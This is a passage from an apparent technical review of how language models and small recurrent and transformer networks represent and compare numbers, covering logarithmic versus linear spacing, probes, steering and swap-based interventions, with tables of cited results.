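| Pair | Linear spacing | Logarithmic spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 10 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 20 | 18 | 1.00 |
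| 1 and 20 | 19 | 1.30 |

The pair 10 and 20 is the most informative because the numbers are ten times as far apart as 1 and 2 under linear spacing but equally far apart under logarithmic spacing.

Researchers often rank the pairs from closest to farthest and correlate the network's ranking with the predicted one. In this example, the rankings predicted by linear and logarithmic spacing correlate at .71, so a network with perfectly logarithmic spacing would still correlate at .71 with the linear prediction. A correlation that high is therefore weak evidence for linear spacing until it is compared with the correlation for logarithmic spacing.

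The distance measure also matters, because a thermometer code looks evenly spaced by straight-line distance but compressed by cosine distance. A finding that holds for both measures is much more convincing than a result that holds for just one.

Probes and distance matrices can also give different results, because a distance matrix depends on the whole state while a probe can pick out one small part of it. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least .95, although the principal components explained less than 40% of the variance.

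### Logarithmic or linear?

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, had six models copy numbers from groups around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and recorded the state just before each model produced its copy. They then measured how the gap between one group and the next changed along a single direction. If each gap is β times the previous one, linear spacing gives β = 10, logarithmic spacing gives β = 1, and a β below 1 means the spacing is even more compressed than logarithmic.

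They found the direction both with PCA and with partial least squares, a kind of linear probe they trained on the raw numbers.

| Model | β from PCA | β from trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Mistral's spacing looks logarithmic with PCA and roughly linear with a trained probe (the probe figure has a standard deviation of 8.28). AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that training a probe on raw values favours directions that match the spacing of those values, while PCA preserves the existing spacing. The two columns often come from different layers, which may also contribute to the difference. The PCA figure for Llama-3.1-8B is hard to interpret because its numbers were only loosely in order (a rank correlation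 of .41).

Number length is a more serious problem because numbers gain about one digit from each group to the next, so a state that encoded only length would also give β = 1. AlQuabeh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random strings of letters. The main direction explained less of the variance for letters (16% to 24%) than for numbers (31% to 60%), so the models probably represent more than length. But in Mistral and Pythia the letter strings were also ordered by length, with a rank correlation of .89 and strongly compressed spacing, so length could account for part of the number line in those models.

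The best-known result on the other side comes from Zhu, Dai and Sui's *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024). They gave Llama-2 and Mistral models addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to read the numbers from the models' internal states. The probes' estimates correlated very highly with the true values, and more flexible, nonlinear probes did no better.

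In all their experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained the probes to predict log₂ of the number, to keep the calculations stable. So they showed that a weighted sum of activities gives the logarithm, as a logarithmic code predicts. But AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli both treat this result as a claim that numbers are evenly spaced. Much of the dispute comes from using "linear" both for the form of the probe and for the spacing of the numbers.

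The estimates are also less precise than the high correlations suggest. Fewer than half were within 1% of the true number. Across numbers of 2 to 10 digits, log₂ of the number has a standard deviation of about 8.6, so a probe with an R² of .999 can still have a typical error of 0.27 in log₂, or about 20% of the number.

A linear probe can predict raw values from a smooth code that isn't evenly spaced, especially over a narrow range. Suppose a state stores only log n. Between 100 and 120, the logarithm is so close to a straight line that a linear probe could recover every number to within half a unit. Over all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the probe's R² would still be .76. If the state also stored the square of the logarithm, so that the numbers followed a curve through two dimensions, R² would rise above .9.

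Later evidence mostly favours compressed spacing. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) tested the language models inside systems that process images and text. For the numbers 1 to 100, a logarithmic curve explained 95% of the variance along the main direction in the stronger group, while a straight line explained 73%. The weaker group showed much less logarithmic or linear order. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* found that probes on Qwen3-4B-Base could read the difference between two quantities much more accurately on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one.

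### Digits on circles and numbers as waves

Levy and Geva found digits in the internal states of Llama 3 8B, even though the model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999 and so has no obvious need to represent them. They trained probes to place each digit on a circle with ten positions, 36 degrees apart. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for other bases were typically no more than 20% accurate. Probes that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions recovered it less than 1% of the time.

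The whole-number test is much stricter than the digit test. A reading has to be within 0.09 degrees to identify one of 2,000 positions, but only within 18 degrees to identify a digit. The failure shows that this reading of the whole value is imprecise, but the states could still contain a rough magnitude. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the states may contain several codes at once. They also suggest that digits might be useful because small errors are less likely to change them. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 in a magnitude code, but an error of that size in each digit's position would leave all three digits unchanged.

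Their comparison test is stronger evidence against a magnitude code. Llama had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. With a noisy magnitude code, errors should be most common when only the units differ, because those numbers are closest, but the error rates were 6% for units, 3% for tens and 8% for hundreds.

Circles make comparison harder, though, because they put 9 next to 0, and no straight line through a circle puts all ten digits in order. A network that compares digits stored this way has to compute their order in later processing.

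A sinusoidal code extends the clock to whole numbers with several hands that turn at different speeds. Suppose three hands complete a turn every 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers, respectively. From 473 to 478, the fastest hand makes half a turn, while the slowest moves less than 2 degrees. The fast hand distinguishes close numbers and the slow one shows rough size, so a single state can hold both digit-like and magnitude-like information.

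Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, designed a probe around such waves and tested it on the embeddings of 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. In most models, the probe recovered the exact number almost every time, including numbers left out of its training, and it beat both linear and logarithmic probes. It did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, yet that model got fewer than 0.4% of additions and subtractions wrong, so a model evidently doesn't need a code that this probe can read to do arithmetic well.

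The waves are also similar across models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the same three families. The models' distance matrices agreed more closely for numbers than for random pieces of text, and all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies.

This agreement may come from the training text rather than from a shared method of calculation. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. The same pattern appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM (a recurrent network) on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger wave of period 10, but a linear probe read the last digit from its embeddings no better than chance. A probe of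 the transformer's embeddings scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Suppose, for example, that a network stores each two-digit number as the sum of its digits. On average, numbers ending in 7 have a value one higher than numbers ending in 6, which produces a wave of period 10. But 25, 34 and 43 all have the value 7, so nobody can recover the last digit from the code. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that a wave is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of linear reading.

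### Cacioli's test of logarithmic geometry

Cacioli tried to settle the dispute with methods from the study of human perception. He preregistered his hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. His main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. He put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five short sentences, averaged the internal states for each number, and measured the distance between the averages for all 325 pairs. He did the same for 19 durations, from a second to a year, and 14 lengths, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

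Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in all 96 combinations of model, type of quantity and layer (the upper 16 layers of each model). Cosine and straight-line distance gave the same result, which is evidence against a plain thermometer code. For numbers in Llama's best-fitting layers, the correlation was .93 to .96 with the logarithmic prediction, compared with .51 to .69 for the linear prediction.

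These 96 confirmations are more realistically counted as six results, one for each of three types of quantity in each of two models. Each layer adds to the state it receives from the layer below, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar geometry and their results are not independent. The geometry of numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, also favoured logarithmic spacing but fitted it less closely.

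Cacioli tested whether length or frequency, rather than magnitude, could explain the pattern. The logarithm of the number accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance in distances, while digit count accounted for only 8% to 15%. He also tested 26 nouns about as predictable to the model as the numbers. Distances between the nouns followed their meanings and had little to do with their frequency. Length and frequency alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the geometry.

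The test is much less informative about digit codes. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards, all but one (15) end in 0, so the units digit hardly varied. Cacioli planned to look for waves only if the logarithmic and similar models fitted badly (an R² below .20), which they never did, so he didn't run that analysis. His results show that magnitude dominates the large-scale arrangement of these numbers, but circles and waves could exist alongside it.

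#### Geometry and answers

The models behaved differently despite their shared geometry. On the mixed-form questions (such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight"), Mistral's estimated Weber fraction was 0.53, far above Llama's 0.20, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. Llama's estimate lies within the human range, which Cacioli puts at 0.10 to 0.25, but its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen's estimate was 0.18, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.53. These intervals are too wide to show whether either model's Weber fraction is human-like.

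The separation is clearer in Llama's base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Its geometry was at least as logarithmic as the instruction-tuned version's, but it answered the same questions at chance. Llama and Mistral also performed at chance on durations and lengths, despite having logarithmic geometry for both. That result is harder to interpret because the questions mixed units. The models may have failed at converting minutes to seconds rather than at comparing the quantities. Cacioli had planned to run a single-unit version if this happened, but he did not.

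Errors depend on how much each state varies as well as on the spacing between states, so the spacing alone does not determine them. One version of the analogue view requires this variation to grow in proportion to the number. A follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), concludes that transformers' magnitude representations lack this property.

#### The steering test

Cacioli also tested whether the models use the magnitude direction. He trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm, pushed the states along the probe's direction while each model compared two quantities, and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. He used pushes in ten random directions as a control. The preregistered version failed because the models answered questions about ordinary numerals almost perfectly, and the pushes could change little. He then ran an exploratory test with the mixed-form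 questions.

| Model and layer | Mean change in probability | Size relative to random pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | .028 | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | .001 or .011 | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | .011 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | .001 | 2.29 times |

Pushes in the earlier layers had larger effects, while the logarithmic geometry was clearest in layers 23 and 22. The paper gives the effect at Llama's layer 23 as .001 in its table but .011 in its text, against .009 for random pushes. The figures in the text match the ratio of 1.22, so they may well be correct. If so, the effect at layer 23 was about 40% of the effect at layer 5, rather than about 4%. Either way, pushes along the magnitude direction at layer 23 had hardly more effect than random ones.

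The probe's direction is uncertain. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any 26 values exactly, even if the researcher shuffles the numbers first. Cacioli's probe had an R² of 1.0 at every layer, but this doesn't show how well the states encode magnitude, and many other directions would have fitted just as well. He did confirm that the direction of greatest variation had a correlation above .80 with log magnitude, so the probe's direction was probably related to magnitude.

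A model may use magnitude even if steering has only a weak effect in a late layer. It might already have made the comparison by then, or it might use magnitude in a way that steering along a single direction doesn't affect. The steering test is suggestive evidence that early layers use magnitude, and weak evidence that later layers don't. Of the seven preregistered hypotheses, the data supported only one in both models, the hypothesis about logarithmic geometry.

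Cacioli suggests that the spacing is compressed because small numbers are much more common than large ones in training text. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a number n fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. Training frequency produces size effects in small comparison networks, but Cacioli did not vary it here. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues study the link across nine models with documented training data in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, and describe the causes of the compression as still unclear.

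### When a probe outperforms the model

For the seven open models that did badly on mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, Yuchi and colleagues got much more accurate answers by applying a linear classifier to the models' internal states at the end of the question. The classifier picked the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The table also shows the effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task.

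| Model | Probe | Model's answers | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
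| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The comparison between probe and model was uneven, because the probe trained on many labelled pairs while the model had only one worked example. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of the models' answers from 57.3% to 91.6%, so the models could learn to answer these questions with comparable training.

#### Close pairs

Yuchi and colleagues also tried a less direct method, training probes to estimate the logarithm of each number from the state at its last token and then comparing the two estimates. This worked well for distant pairs but got worse when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and it was no better than guessing when they were within about 15% of each other. The direct classifier was also less accurate on close pairs, but it generally did better than the probes, and much better in four of the seven models.

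Part of the reason is that comparing two estimates combines their errors. If each estimate is typically off by 3%, the errors for 570 and 580 are about 17 each, and the error in their difference is about 24. The true difference is only 10, so comparing the estimates gives the right answer about 66% of the time. The direct classifier reads a state that comes after both numbers and the question. By then, the model may have compared the numbers using details that the separate estimates miss, such as individual digits.

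A high classifier score doesn't prove that the model compared the numbers, because the classifier could be doing the comparison itself. If the final state contains log a along one direction and log b along another, a linear classifier with opposite weights on the two directions can compute the difference, and the sign of that difference shows which number is larger.

Yuchi and colleagues trained another probe to estimate log₂(a/b) from the final state, and in every model it did better than comparing two separate estimates. In three models it did about as well as the direct classifier, but in the other four the classifier was far more reliable on close pairs. The researchers suggest that these four models make the comparison internally. That seems plausible, although the classifier also had the advantage of being trained on the exact judgement it had to make.

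#### What fine-tuning adds

To test whether better internal information leads to better answers, Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, training them both to answer correctly and to make their internal states easier for the comparison probe to read. Average accuracy rose to 94.8%, 3.2 percentage points above ordinary fine-tuning. Six models improved, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse.

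This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the training and the answers changed. But the extra objective also trained each model further on which number was larger, and it altered the states and the answers together. So the improvement doesn't show that a model uses the same direction as the probe when it answers. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that they did not intervene on the states while the models were answering.

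### The same arrangement in different places

A probe that works on one kind of text can fail on another. Across ordinary and scientific notation, the best probe of Mistral-7B had a median error of 2.3% on Yuchi and colleagues' fixed questions, but 19% on numbers in scientific papers. Training on ordinary notation and testing on scientific notation reduced R² to .56, and the reverse reduced it to .34.

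*The Representational Geometry of Number* examines how BERT, GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models represent the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, and whether a number is even or prime. The numbers kept nearly the same arrangement across tasks. After the states from one task were rotated and resized to match those from another, the average mismatch was about .010, compared with .077 to .273 when the numbers were shuffled. But in Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions for one task usually explained less than 20% of the variance in another. This suggests one reason a probe trained on one task may fail on another even when their distance matrices match. The model may place the same number line in a different part of its state for each task.

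The same work reports that Qwen2.5-Math separates magnitude from parity (whether a number is odd or even), because their directions meet at 88.8 degrees. The direction for prime numbers meets the magnitude direction at 68.8 degrees. The choice of numbers may largely explain these angles. From 1 to 9, odd and even numbers both average 5, so parity is unrelated to size. The primes average 4.25 and the composite numbers 6.75, so a direction that separates them should also tilt towards magnitude.

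The models' states showed strong distance and ratio effects when cosine similarity was used in place of response time. The size effect was less consistent in Qwen2.5-Math, which showed it in sentences about larger numbers but not in those about smaller ones. The comparison sentences already contained a correct answer, as in "A number bigger than two is three", so the models never had to choose one. The effects therefore describe only how similar the states are.

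The geometry is less tidy in ordinary text. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict the order of magnitude of numbers in web pages. The best R² on new examples was .54 to .69 across three models. The average states for different orders of magnitude did not form a clear line, and four or five dimensions were needed to account for 90% of their variance. But Štefánik and colleagues, using a wave-based probe on everyday sentences, recovered exact numbers more than 90% of the time in most of their tests. The two teams used different models and texts, so their results don't conflict directly, but they show that a poor score from a linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

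### Information a network may not use

A probe that works on numbers it wasn't trained on shows that a state contains information about them. PCA and distance matrices can also show that the numbers are in order and how the gaps between them change. None of these methods can show that the network uses the information.

Suppose a state has two activities, one equal to log n and the other unrelated to n, and all outgoing connections from the first have zero weight. A probe would decode n perfectly, and the distance matrix could look clearly logarithmic, but n would have no effect on the output.

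Even when a network uses magnitude, it may not use the most visible part of the geometry. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the internal states for numbers lie along a curve, but Hindupur and colleagues found that the model largely relies on a single straight direction to compare them. They could learn this only by changing the states and checking whether the answers changed.

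## What do interventions on internal states show?

In an intervention, researchers change part of a network's internal state while it processes an input to see whether the answer changes. One kind is steering along a probe's direction, as Cacioli did. Steering lets researchers predict only which way the answer should shift, while a swap test lets them predict the exact answer.

### The swap test, step by step

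Grant and colleagues used swaps to find out how their networks keep track of a quantity. Each network receives 1 to 20 items followed by a trigger symbol, and must then give one response per item followed by an end symbol. Training left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17, but the accuracy test included them.

One algorithm for this task keeps two variables. The count goes up by one with each item and down by one with each response, while the phase records whether the trigger has appeared. The algorithm stops when the count returns to zero after the trigger. A test of whether a network holds such a count goes like this:

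1. Run the network on a source input and pause it after one item, when the count should be 1.
2. Run it on a target input and pause it after two items, when the count should be 2.
3. Copy the part of the source state that seems to hold the count into the target state, and leave the rest alone.
4. Let the network continue from the altered state. Suppose it reads two more items and then the trigger.
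5. Compare its output with the algorithm's. Without the swap, the network should give four responses. With the swap, the count goes from 1 to 3, so it should give three and stop.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials on which the network does what the algorithm predicts. Grant and colleagues scored a trial as correct only if every remaining response and the end symbol were right, so one extra response counted as a failure. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the general standard that matching interventions on the algorithm and the network should lead to the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind this, partly to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories about how a model works.

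The score needs a baseline because some swaps are between runs with the same count and so change nothing. If all quantities are equally likely and the researchers pause each run at a random item or response, this happens about 8% of the time. A network with no count could therefore score about 8%.

### Finding the part to swap

Step 3 is the hard part because a network rarely keeps one variable in one unit. Suppose a state has two activities, the count plus the phase and the count minus the phase, where the phase is 0 before the trigger and 1 after it. A source with count 8 and phase 0 has the state (8, 8), and a target with count 3 and phase 1 has the state (4, 2).

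Copying only the first activity gives (8, 2), which is a count of 5 and a meaningless phase of 3. The sum of the two activities depends only on the count, and their difference only on the phase, so copying the sum and keeping the difference gives (9, 7), which is the intended count of 8 and phase of 1.

The sum and the difference are directions at right angles to each other, rotated 45 degrees from the original axes. Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation like this automatically. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains, the method learns a small set of directions such that swaps along them produce the proposed algorithm's outputs. In the notation that Grant and colleagues use,

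new state = Q⁻¹[(1 − D)Q × target + D × Q × source].

Here Q rotates the state, D selects the rotated coordinates that should hold the variable, and Q⁻¹ rotates the result back. The search adjusts Q while the network's weights stay fixed. Grant and colleagues fitted Q in each search on 10,000 swaps and tested it on new ones.

The interventions also showed how easily someone looking only at activities could mistake individual units for the counter. In a network with 20 units, the activities of two units visibly followed the count. Copying both transferred the count on only 39.9% of trials, and the failures had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. A more flexible form of the search found a single direction, drawing on all 20 units, that transferred the count on 82.6% of trials.

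### A swappable count on a continuous scale

Grant and colleagues tested two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. When items and responses had different symbols, swapping the count succeeded on 94.6% of trials in GRUs and 99.3% in LSTMs. The researchers also tested whether the networks instead kept one total of items seen and another of responses given, and stopped when the two matched. Swapping the total of items seen succeeded on only 48.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. This is good evidence that the networks kept a single running count, although the swapped part could be as large as half of a 128-dimensional state.

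Swaps failed more often for larger counts and larger changes, perhaps partly because large counts were rare in the networks' training. They were also rare in the data used to search for where the network stores counts. With the sampling that Grant and colleagues describe, counts of 1 to 3 make up about 37% of the states and counts above 15 only about 3%. The search therefore had few examples for locating large counts, and some of the failures may come from the search rather than the network.

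A slightly inaccurate rotation could also explain why large changes fail more often. Suppose a swap moves the count by 97% of the intended amount. Changing 3 to 5 then gives 4.94, which is closest to 5, but changing 2 to 20 gives 19.46, which is closer to 19 than to 20. This could happen even if the network never miscounts. The pattern still suggests a continuous scale, because a count can't move 97% of the way between two values unless there are intermediate values. That supports Grant and colleagues' description of the count as graded as well as symbol-like, but it doesn't show that the network itself is less certain about large numbers. Training the search on equal numbers of small and large counts would help to separate these explanations.

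### When two programs both fit

The rotation worked much less well in GRUs when items and responses used the same symbol, with swaps of the count succeeding on only 37.0% of trials. Grant and colleagues therefore tried a more flexible search that allows any invertible linear map (one that can be undone exactly), including maps that stretch the state or change the angles between directions.

There is a good reason to allow this. Suppose the first activity equals the count plus the phase, and the second equals the phase alone. To read the count, we have to subtract the second activity from the first, but to change the count, we should change only the first. A rotation can't do both, because it has to write a variable along the same direction it reads from. For a single direction, the more flexible swap is

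new state = target + u × (w·source − w·target),

where w is the direction for reading the variable and u is the direction for writing it. In a rotation, u and w are the same.

| Network and symbols | Count, rotation | Items seen, rotation | Count, flexible map | Items seen, flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, separate symbols | 94.6% | 48.1% | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| GRU, shared symbol | 37.0% | 25.0% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
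| LSTM, separate symbols | 99.3% | 54.2% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| LSTM, shared symbol | 95.8% | 86.0% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

With the flexible map, GRUs that used a shared symbol scored above 95% for both programs, even though the programs make different predictions. Suppose the source has read five items and given two responses, leaving three, and the target has read seven items and given one response, leaving six. Replacing the target's running count with the source's should leave three responses to go. Replacing its total of items seen should leave four, because the target then has five items and one response.

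A state that held only the number of remaining responses could not support the second swap, because three responses could remain whether the network started with five items or eight. So the states probably kept some trace of the original total. The flexible map can read that trace and write the result wherever the network stores the information that determines when it stops. The high score shows that researchers can make the network behave as if it kept two totals, but not that it normally works that way.

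Grant and colleagues note that the running count is the difference between the two totals, which may be why both programs fit. They don't conclude that these GRUs have a distinct count like the one in the networks with separate symbols. As a negative control, they also tested a third program, which moves along a fixed interval in steps whose size depends on the number of items. Even with the flexible map, it scored only 72.2% with separate symbols and 89.4% with a shared one. The map therefore can't fit every program equally well, although 89.4% is uncomfortably high for a negative control.

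### Transformers that recompute the answer

Swaps can also show that a network has no running count. Grant and colleagues replaced the whole state of small transformers at one position, after the first layer, with the state from another run. A recurrent network would have continued from the new count. On 96.4% of trials, the transformers continued as if no swap had been made. When the researchers searched for a count to swap, the scores were 11% to 13%, not far above the roughly 8% that a network without a count could get.

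A different program fits these transformers better. It gives each item a value of +1 and each response a value of −1, and recomputes the total from all the values at every step. Swapping these values succeeded on 80.0% of trials. When the researchers added filler symbols, so that an item's position no longer revealed how many had come before it, the success rate rose to 93.5%, so the original transformers had probably relied partly on position.

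The small transformers had to do this because of their design. Grant and colleagues prove that a running total updated *t* times needs at least *t* layers, because each layer can pass the total along by only one step. Two layers are far too few to carry a count through 20 items. The limit is much less severe for large language models, which have dozens of layers and can also write down intermediate results.

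### Earlier tests on language models

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied number comparison in a real language model, the smallest version of GPT-2. They gave it unfinished sentences, such as one about a war that began in 1732 and ended in a year starting with 17, and looked at which two digits it predicted next. In that example, a valid ending is greater than 32. On average, the probability of valid endings exceeded the probability of invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points.

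To find the parts responsible, researchers replaced the starting year, which ended in 32, with one ending in 01, but fed the replacement only to selected parts of the model. If those parts mattered, the model would favour any year after 01, including years before 32. They found seven attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the last four feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The heads carry the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the feed-forward layers raise the probability of later years.

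When Hanna and colleagues gave the true starting year only to this circuit, the gap between valid and invalid endings was still 72.7 points, so the circuit was mostly sufficient for the task. When they gave it to every part of the model except the circuit, the gap fell to −36.6 points. The model then favoured invalid endings, which showed that the circuit was also necessary.

No single unit did the comparison. In one feed-forward layer with 3,072 units, each important unit made some years more likely and others less likely, and the top ten's combined contributions approximated "greater than". The states were also ordered by year, but removing the main ordered dimensions hardly changed the model's performance, so the model evidently did not depend mainly on them. Removing everything about the year that a linear method could extract from the attention heads' output reduced the gap only from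 81.7 to 64.7 points.

The circuit also worked for rising prices, but it was not a general comparison rule. GPT-2 also used it when a sentence gave the year something ended and the model had to predict the year it started, and it wrongly predicted a start later than the end. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorised answers and a general understanding of numbers. GPT-2 is now very old, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models, but the two-way test remains a useful standard.

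In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use magnitudes that they have to recall, with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They found directions in the models' states that predicted each person's birth year, then shifted the state for the second name by a fixed amount along the main direction. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this changed more answers than a random shift did. The same was true for years of death, and for birth years in Mistral and Qwen. The shifts worked only in roughly the first half of the layers.

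For latitude, the effect differed little from that of random pushes. We can't conclude much from this about how the model represents latitude, because even with the best wording, the model answered only 56% of the latitude questions correctly, which is close to guessing.

A bigger problem is that El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every change of answer, whatever its direction. If a push makes the second person seem younger, it should change "no" to "yes" but never "yes" to "no". Counting both kinds of change makes it hard to tell a shift in the apparent birth year from general disruption. Random pushes control for some of the disruption, but a direction along which states vary a lot may be more disruptive than a random one. A stricter test would shift the year by a known amount, such as 20 years, and check that the apparent birth order reverses only for people born less than 20 years apart.

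### How Qwen compares two numbers

The most complete account so far comes from Hindupur and colleagues, who traced a comparison through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the numbers to the answer. In a typical trial, the model must find the maximum of 99 and 61 in the source prompt, and of 12 and 61 in the target prompt. It normally answers 61 to the target. If the researchers copy over the internal state that makes the model choose the first number, it should answer 12 instead.

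When a swap worked, the model gave 12 as the maximum of 12 and 61. It didn't answer 99, so the swap had changed which position won without carrying over the winning value. The model evidently works out where the larger number is and then takes the answer from that position. The baseline rate for this answer is close to zero, since the model wouldn't normally give it.

The swaps helped to locate each step of the comparison in the middle of the model's 28 layers:

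- By layer 13, each number has a position along a single magnitude direction. The position rises steadily with the number, roughly in line with its logarithm.
- One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's magnitude to the second number's place in the text. The two magnitudes then lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so together they form a plane.
- Six units in layer 14 divide this plane into regions. Some compare the numbers only within a limited range, and others mainly identify the range.
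- Six units in layer 15 combine these results and help to write the answer along a single direction that has nearly two values.

The table shows how often copying each part changed the answer as predicted, in 400 trials that the researchers had not used to find the directions. In each trial, the source and the target differed in only one of the two numbers.

| Part copied from the source | First number differs | Second number differs |
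|---|---|---|
| Whole state at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| Magnitude direction at the first number | 94.0% | – |
| First number's direction after the attention head | 71.0% | – |
| Magnitude direction at the second number | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Plane with both magnitudes | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Answer direction, layer 15 | 100.0% | 65.5% |

A magnitude code therefore feeds a rule-like output. The step between them looks more like a set of smaller comparisons than a single subtraction, so it may not generalise beyond the ranges those comparisons cover. Hindupur and colleagues found similar magnitude directions for three-digit numbers, but they did not trace the rest of the comparison for those numbers.

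Four results support the account. Copying the second number's magnitude direction had no effect when only the first number differed, as the account predicts. A second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction for the first number, with the same score. When the researchers set the two magnitudes in the plane to chosen values, the model's answers changed as predicted. Copying the plane became much less effective when they froze the 12 comparison units, so the copying was working through the units the account describes.

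#### Results that fit less well

Copying the whole state at the first number worked on only 7.2% of trials, even though it includes the direction that worked on 94.0%. Something else in the state must counteract the change in magnitude. The researchers reasonably treat the whole-state swap as a reference point rather than an upper limit. But the search selected its direction because swaps along it changed the answer. It may therefore have found an unusually effective way to control the model, and 94.0% may overstate how much the model normally relies on magnitude at that point.

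The answer direction is also less general than its perfect score suggests. The researchers fitted it on trials in which the first number differed, and it worked on only 65.5% of trials in which the second number differed. It should have worked equally well on both if it represented which number is larger as a single variable.

With three numbers, the swaps changed too few answers for the usual score to be informative. Hindupur and colleagues instead measured how far each swap shifted the model's preference between the possible answers. They found that the model encodes whether each number is the largest so far, and that an attention head later combines this information. This account is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in the two-number case.

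#### Close pairs

All the pairs in the two-digit swaps had different leading digits and were at least 10 apart. The researchers needed different leading digits because they scored the first digit of the answer, which is the same for 43 and 47. Together, the two conditions exclude 765 of the 4,005 possible pairs, including all the closest ones, such as 47 and 48 or 49 and 51.

Pairs that share a tens digit best distinguish a magnitude code from digit comparison, but the tens digits always differed in these swap tests, so a model that registered only the tens digit could pass them all. Qwen answered all 8,010 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers correctly, so it must have some way of handling close numbers. It might read the same magnitude directions very precisely, or compare the units digits separately when the tens match. A test with close pairs should be feasible, because Hindupur and colleagues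 also scored the whole generated number and got nearly the same results for the magnitude directions.

#### Sufficient or necessary?

The swaps show that changing the magnitudes is often enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs those magnitudes, because it may be able to reach the same answer another way. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that language models can compensate when researchers remove a part. To show necessity, they would have to remove the magnitude directions and find that the model could no longer compare numbers. The tests also cover only bare numerals, whereas interventions on measured quantities must handle number and unit cues separately.

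### Can a flexible search find any algorithm?

The main objection to these methods is that a flexible enough search will find whatever algorithm the researchers propose. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between states and variables can take any invertible form, then under fairly mild assumptions, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each input produces a different state and that for each output there is a state that can produce it. The map itself can then compute the variable and select a state that leads to the required answer, just as a very flexible probe can compute something that the network never computed.

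The problem also appears in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether models could name the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. With a flexible nonlinear map, the proposed algorithm scored 100% on untrained language models with random weights. It also fitted small trained models that couldn't do the task. If the map is unrestricted, a perfect score is therefore very weak evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

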